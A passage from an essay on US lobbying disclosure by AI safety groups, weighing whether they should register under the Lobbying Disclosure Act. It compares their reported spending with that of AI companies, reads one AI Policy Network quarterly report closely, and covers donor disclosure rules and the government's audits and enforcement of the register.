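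The other argument is that researchers would lose their standing as neutral experts if they registered. The closest public statements come from RAND and CSET, which insist that funders do not influence their findings, but those statements concern donors rather than registration. A university or think tank might reasonably worry about how journalists and other scholars would see the lobbyist label. The label seems to matter less in Congress. Academics told the Associated Press that members were more willing to listen to well-known technology companies than to impartial experts. An institution can also limit the effect by leaving lobbying to a few staff, since the quarterly report names only people who qualify as lobbyists.

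### Attacks on visible groups

Green-Lowe says some organisations, which he doesn't name, keep quiet to avoid controversy or attacks from politicians such as Senator Ted Cruz. He thinks they are wrong, but their worry is reasonable. If voters and politicians come to see AI safety as one party's cause, it could lose the support in the other party that any bill would need to pass.

An April 2026 article in the Washington Examiner shows how opponents can use lobbying records. The Examiner reported that Encode and the Secure AI Project had hired the same Nebraska firm within days of each other in early January. The two groups spent nearly $50,000 on lobbying in the state by mid-March. On 15 January a Republican legislator introduced the bill they supported, which would require companies with AI chatbots to publish safety plans. The Examiner combined these records with similar ones from Utah and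 Tennessee to describe a coordinated campaign by groups with ties to the Left.

Disclosure gave the paper useful material, including the dates, the spending and the shared firm. But the political charge rested mostly on Encode's tax filings, its staff's past work for Democrats, and the Secure AI Project's links to Open Philanthropy. The article does not show that the bill lost any votes because of the story, or that the groups would have escaped attention without the records. The disclosures were also state filings about a campaign for a specific bill, so a group that only publishes research would have had much less to report.

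Groups that stay off the register get attacked anyway. Politico published a critical investigation of Horizon's fellowship in 2023, and the Washington Examiner published another in 2025. In *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*, Roytburg (2025) reported that Sacks's attack on the "Doomer Industrial Complex" was based on work by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who had traced the funding of hundreds of organisations, including university labs and blogs. Staying unregistered probably keeps some details from opponents, but it does little to hide who the donors are.

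### Green-Lowe's objection to a low profile

Green-Lowe argued in 2025 that a low profile fails whether or not officials see through it. If a safety group successfully presents itself as a mainstream national security think tank that happens to cover AI, politicians have no special reason to call it in an AI emergency, since Washington has thousands of policy professionals, most with better connections or credentials. If officials see through the presentation, they won't trust the group because it misrepresented itself.

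I think the second half of this is stronger than the first, at least for groups that really are hiding their focus.

RAND is a counterexample to the first half. It is a mainstream institution with a broad agenda, and officials listened to it on AI. Senator Mitt Romney said that testimony from Alstott and others had underscored his fear of the technology, and Matheny told colleagues in October 2023 that RAND's analyses had informed new export controls, according to the Washington Examiner. But RAND didn't have to pretend to be mainstream. A small group founded to prevent AI catastrophes would have to, and it would have more to lose if a reporter or a Senate aide noticed the pretense.

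Green-Lowe also doubted that researchers influence policy as much as they believe. He suggested they ask themselves which officials they had spoken to that month, and whether any had promised to sponsor, edit or vote for a bill as a result. A researcher who can name such officials has probably been making lobbying contacts. Green-Lowe added that ten researchers who each spend a tenth of their time on advocacy probably achieve no more than one full-time advocate, because they get too little practice. But dividing advocacy among many staff is one of the simplest ways for a group to stay below the LDA's 20% threshold.

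## What the filings show about safety groups, companies and funders

The case for registering depends partly on how much the public can learn from the filings. They show that safety groups spend far less on lobbying than AI companies do. They reveal much less about what a group asked for, and they rarely show whose money it used.

### What safety groups report spending

ARI's $230,000 for the third quarter of 2024 is the largest quarterly figure in the table below. Encode AI (2025) reported $50,000 for the second quarter of 2025. The American Security Fund, a nonprofit that works on AI safety and biosecurity, lobbies through an outside firm, Allegiance Strategies (2026), which reported $30,000 in income from it. The figure for CAIP comes from Legis1, a site that summarises lobbying filings, and the figure for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund comes from Bordelon's 2024 article.

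| Group | Quarter | Reported lobbying spending |
|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety Action Fund | Q4 2023 | Close to $100,000 |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | Q3 2024 | $230,000 |
| Center for AI Policy | Q2 2025 | $74,165 |
| Encode | Q2 2025 | $50,000 |
| American Security Fund | Q2 2026 | $30,000 |

The table's figures come from different quarters, so they show rough scale but don't support a ranking. According to Legis1, CAIP also spent $77,591 in the first quarter of 2025, which brings its total to about $152,000 for the first half of 2025, the year it closed. Legis1 gives two different running totals for CAIP, $483,720 and $531,720, but both put its reported lobbying at roughly half a million dollars over its short life.

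CAIP was built around lobbying, but it reported less than a fifth of its costs as lobbying. It needed about $133,000 a month to operate in the spring of 2025, or roughly $400,000 a quarter. The other costs were presumably for research, communications and administration that it didn't count as support for lobbying contacts. A group that does mostly research could have a large Washington operation and very little to report.

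It is easy to count some of this money twice, because an organisation's quarterly total includes its payments to outside firms, and each firm also reports those payments as income. congress.wiki's *Encode AI Corporation* lists $90,000 across three filings and names an outside firm, TheGroup DC. Adding that firm's income from Encode to Encode's own expenses would overstate what Encode spent.

### How much more the companies spend

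In the second quarter of 2026 Anthropic spent $1.97 million on federal lobbying, Nvidia $1.25 million and OpenAI $1.2 million, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026). Their combined $4.42 million was about 147 times what the American Security Fund paid its lobbying firm that quarter.

That ratio is accurate but not very informative, because it compares three rich companies with one small group. The five amounts in the table total about $484,000. If they had all fallen in a single quarter, the three companies would have spent about nine times as much. This is a better guide to the size of the gap, but it is still rough because CAIP no longer exists and ARI's figure is two years old, so ARI may spend much more now.

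The companies' spending has also grown. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) described a further spike in the third quarter. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reported that Meta spent $5.9 million that quarter, the most of any Big Tech company.

There are several reasons not to read these totals as money spent fighting AI safety rules:

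- A company's total covers everything it lobbies about. Anthropic's lobbying in the second quarter dealt with export controls and cybersecurity as well as AI safety standards, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026).
- The totals may not measure the same thing. ARI and Encode both used the LDA's own definitions, while a company may report under the tax code's.
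- Some companies want regulation. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards. Without Anthropic, the nine-to-one ratio falls to about five to one.

A company's total can leave out lobbying by its trade associations. Public Citizen noted that the Data Center Coalition, whose members include OpenAI and Anthropic, hired its own lobbyists in 2025.

Lobbyist counts show the same pattern as spending. Of the 100 organisations that employed the most AI lobbyists in 2025, 91 were companies or corporate trade groups. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce had the most, with 91 lobbyists, followed by Microsoft with 63. Fortune (2026) reported that Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI together employed 307 lobbyists in the first quarter of 2026, more than one for every two members of Congress.

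Public Citizen identified AI lobbyists by searching filings for words such as "artificial intelligence", "data centers" and "autonomous vehicles". Its list of large employers of these lobbyists includes Netflix, Walmart and the American Hospital Association. The lobbyists all work on other subjects too, and most have probably never discussed catastrophic risk with a congressional office. Bloomberg Law's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* (2026) reports that lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, but that figure may also include work unrelated to catastrophic risk.

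Industry outspends safety groups on all of these measures, as the groups often point out. But each safety group that stays off the register makes the gap look wider than it is, because its spending on influence is not counted.

### One quarterly report, line by line

Registrants disclose more than totals. One example is a *Lobbying Report* (2026) that Jeffrey H. Starr signed on 20 April 2026, the deadline for the first quarter. Its registration number belongs to the AI Policy Network, a 501(c)(4) that aims to prepare the US government for powerful AI systems.

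**Issues.** The group reported lobbying under four headings: defence, trade, the budget and science. It named 14 bills, including the Chip Security Act, the AI Risk Evaluation Act and the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, though the opening words it used under three of the headings could easily describe an educational campaign. Those words were about "the awareness of the opportunities and risks of transformative AI", including extreme risks from uncontrolled superintelligence. Under the budget heading, the group listed funding for research on AI alignment and control, as well as funding and a statutory basis for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body.

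**Bodies contacted.** The group reported lobbying the Senate and the House but no agencies, not even the Commerce Department, whose export controls are the subject of several of its bills. In the following quarter, Anthropic's lobbyists met officials at both the Commerce Department and the White House, according to Axios.

The group named six lobbyists and listed their earlier government jobs. Chris Stewart was a member of Congress from 2013 to 2023, and Clay White was his chief of staff. Shaun Taylor and Liam Anderson also worked for Republican members. The other two had worked for Democratic senators, Ethan Saxon as deputy chief of staff to Senator Blumenthal and Carrie Adams as communications director to Senator John Fetterman. The group was evidently trying to reach both parties. In its next *Lobbying Report* (2026), signed in July, it added a second former congressman, Anderson Ferguson.

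Stewart, White and Anderson also appear as lobbyists for Skyline Capitol, an outside firm that registered separately to represent the group. congress.wiki's *AI Policy Network Inc* lists the firm's reported total for this client as $130,000 across four filings. The Secretary of the Senate and Clerk of the House tell organisations to name only their in-house lobbyists on their own reports. If these three work only for the firm, the group disclosed more names than required, and adding up the lobbyists in both sets of filings would count them twice.

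The report leaves out most of what an opponent or a journalist would want to know next. It doesn't identify the members or aides whom the six lobbyists met, or say how often they met. Groups must list the bills they lobbied on, but not whether they supported them. The AI Policy Network's view of an AI whistleblower bill is easy to guess, but a chip maker trying to defeat the Chip Security Act could describe its work in the same words as the network. All six lobbyists appear under all four headings, and the form has only one total for the quarter, so readers can't tell whether the group spent most of its time on chips or on whistleblowers.

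Even the list of bills in a lobbying report can be out of date. Allegiance Strategies named more than twenty bills in its report for the American Security Fund, including the Artificial Intelligence Advancement Act of 2023 and many others that lapsed when the 2023–24 Congress ended. The firm can hardly have been lobbying for those in spring 2026, and presumably carried the list over from older reports.

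Encode AI gave more detail on the same form. It named particular provisions, such as a Pentagon research programme on AI reliability in the annual defence bill and the parts of the 2025 budget bill that would override state AI laws. It also showed which of its two lobbyists had worked on each issue. A group that registers for the sake of openness can therefore tell the public much more than ARI did in its single vague sentence.

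### Why donors rarely appear

The LDA's rule on disclosing funders covers few of them. A registrant must name another organisation as an affiliate if that organisation both contributes more than $5,000 in a quarter towards the registrant's lobbying and actively participates in planning, supervising or controlling it.

The second condition largely determines which funders are disclosed. The Secretary and Clerk count a funder as active if it helps to choose lobbyists, set priorities among bills or design strategy, or if it sits on a committee responsible for lobbying decisions. They treat "merely donating" as passive. A foundation could therefore give a safety group millions of dollars a year and never appear in its filings, provided it left the lobbying decisions to the group. Tax law already gives private foundations a reason to stay out of those decisions. The rule also applies to affiliated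 organisations, so it probably misses individual donors, who were CAIP's main source of money.

ARI's filing with the U.S. Senate for the third quarter of 2024, for example, lists no affiliated organisation, although Williams wrote that ARI had received large grants from Open Philanthropy. This is not necessarily improper, because ARI had nothing to list if Open Philanthropy had no part in directing its lobbying.

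A funder does appear in the filings when it hires lobbyists for itself. Legis1 found two reports for the second quarter of 2026 that list the Open Philanthropy Action Fund as a client of the firm Kyle House Group. Each gives a figure of $110,000, and neither specifies a subject. The reports may be duplicates, so adding the figures could count the same money twice. They show that the funder lobbies, but not which other groups it funds.

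### The case for publishing donors anyway

Some people think that registering is not enough and that safety groups should also name their donors voluntarily. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* makes this argument about elections. Public First Action is a 501(c)(4), so it doesn't have to identify its donors. It gave at least $5.5 million to super PACs, political committees that may spend unlimited sums on campaign advertising but normally have to disclose who funds them. Its only publicly known donor was Anthropic, which had specified that its $20 million could not be used to influence federal elections, so the $5.5 million must have come from other donors whose names are not public.

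Transformer called this ironic, because Public First Action's top policy issue is "Accountability and Transparency". The group's main opponent, Leading the Future, had named all its donors, including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Leading the Future also funds a group that keeps its donors private, but that group isn't its main way of influencing elections. Michael Cohen, who gave $500,000 to the safety side under his own name, said that Public First Action's arrangement "seems pretty standard." The arrangement is standard, but Public First Action asks AI companies to do better than standard practice.

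Quarterly lobbying reports leave out the AI industry's large election donations. According to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026), AI companies, executives and investors donated over $180 million ahead of the 2026 midterms, all of it to super PACs and to groups that don't disclose their donors.

It is less obvious that a group that only lobbies should name its donors. Transformer conceded that ordinary issue advocacy, such as educational events and polling, "arguably does not have a vital need for funding transparency." Lobbying falls between that and buying campaign advertisements. A congressional aide who receives a draft chip-security bill would want to know if a chip company had paid for it. For a safety group, the most relevant conflict of interest is money from AI companies. The group could address much of the concern by disclosing that money or refusing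 it, as CAIP did.

One objection to disclosing donors is that they have a right to privacy and sometimes need it. In *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958), the US Supreme Court stopped Alabama from forcing the civil rights organisation to hand over its membership list, because members whose names had come out had faced reprisals. In 2021 the court struck down a California rule that made charities report their major donors to the state, even though the state was supposed to keep the names confidential. Donors to AI safety groups don't face anything like the violence of the 1950s, but an engineer at an AI company, for example, could damage their career by funding a campaign for rules that the company opposes.

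This reply is much stronger for small donors than for large ones. Nobody needs to know the name of an engineer who gives $500 to understand a group's lobbying, but it matters much more who supplies half the budget, whether a foundation or a billionaire. The largest funders of AI safety are mostly known already. A group could name donors who give above a fairly high threshold and keep the rest private.

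### Who checks the register

The reports that groups do file seem fairly accurate. For *2025 Lobbying Disclosure* (2026), the latest of its yearly audits, GAO asked filers for documents to support a random sample of 101 quarterly reports from mid-2024 to mid-2025. It estimated that filers could document their income or expenses for 94% of reports, and all their named lobbyists for 80%. The worst result was for lobbyists' earlier government jobs, which are among the most useful details in a report like the AI Policy Network's. About 22% of reports may not have disclosed these jobs properly.

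GAO also asked filers how hard the quarterly report was to complete, and 85 of the 95 who answered called it very or somewhat easy. They had already registered, and many were professional lobbyists, so a small nonprofit might find it harder. Even so, the paperwork seems a poor reason not to register.

The audit does not look for organisations that should have registered and didn't. GAO notes that the law doesn't require it to find them, or to check whether a report covers all the lobbying that took place. Enforcement also tends to miss these organisations, because it mostly begins when the Secretary and Clerk notice that a registrant has missed a report. They referred 12,391 missed reports to the US Attorney's office for the years 2016 to 2025, and about 46% of those cases were in compliance by December 2025. The office assigns one full-time coordinator and three part-time paralegals to this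 work, and brings in attorneys as needed. A safety group that wrongly failed to register would probably not hear from GAO, the Secretary and Clerk, or the US Attorney's office unless somebody complained.

The best-known estimate of how many people lobby without registering dates from 2013 and covers every subject, not just AI. The political scientists Tim LaPira and Herschel Thomas sampled names from a commercial directory of Washington lobbyists and policy advocates and looked for them in the register. About half were missing, which suggests roughly one unregistered advocate for every registered lobbyist. Many of the missing people were probably below the legal thresholds for registration. The unregistered share could be higher in AI safety, where Green-Lowe counted almost four researchers for every advocate, but a researcher who only publishes isn't lobbying.
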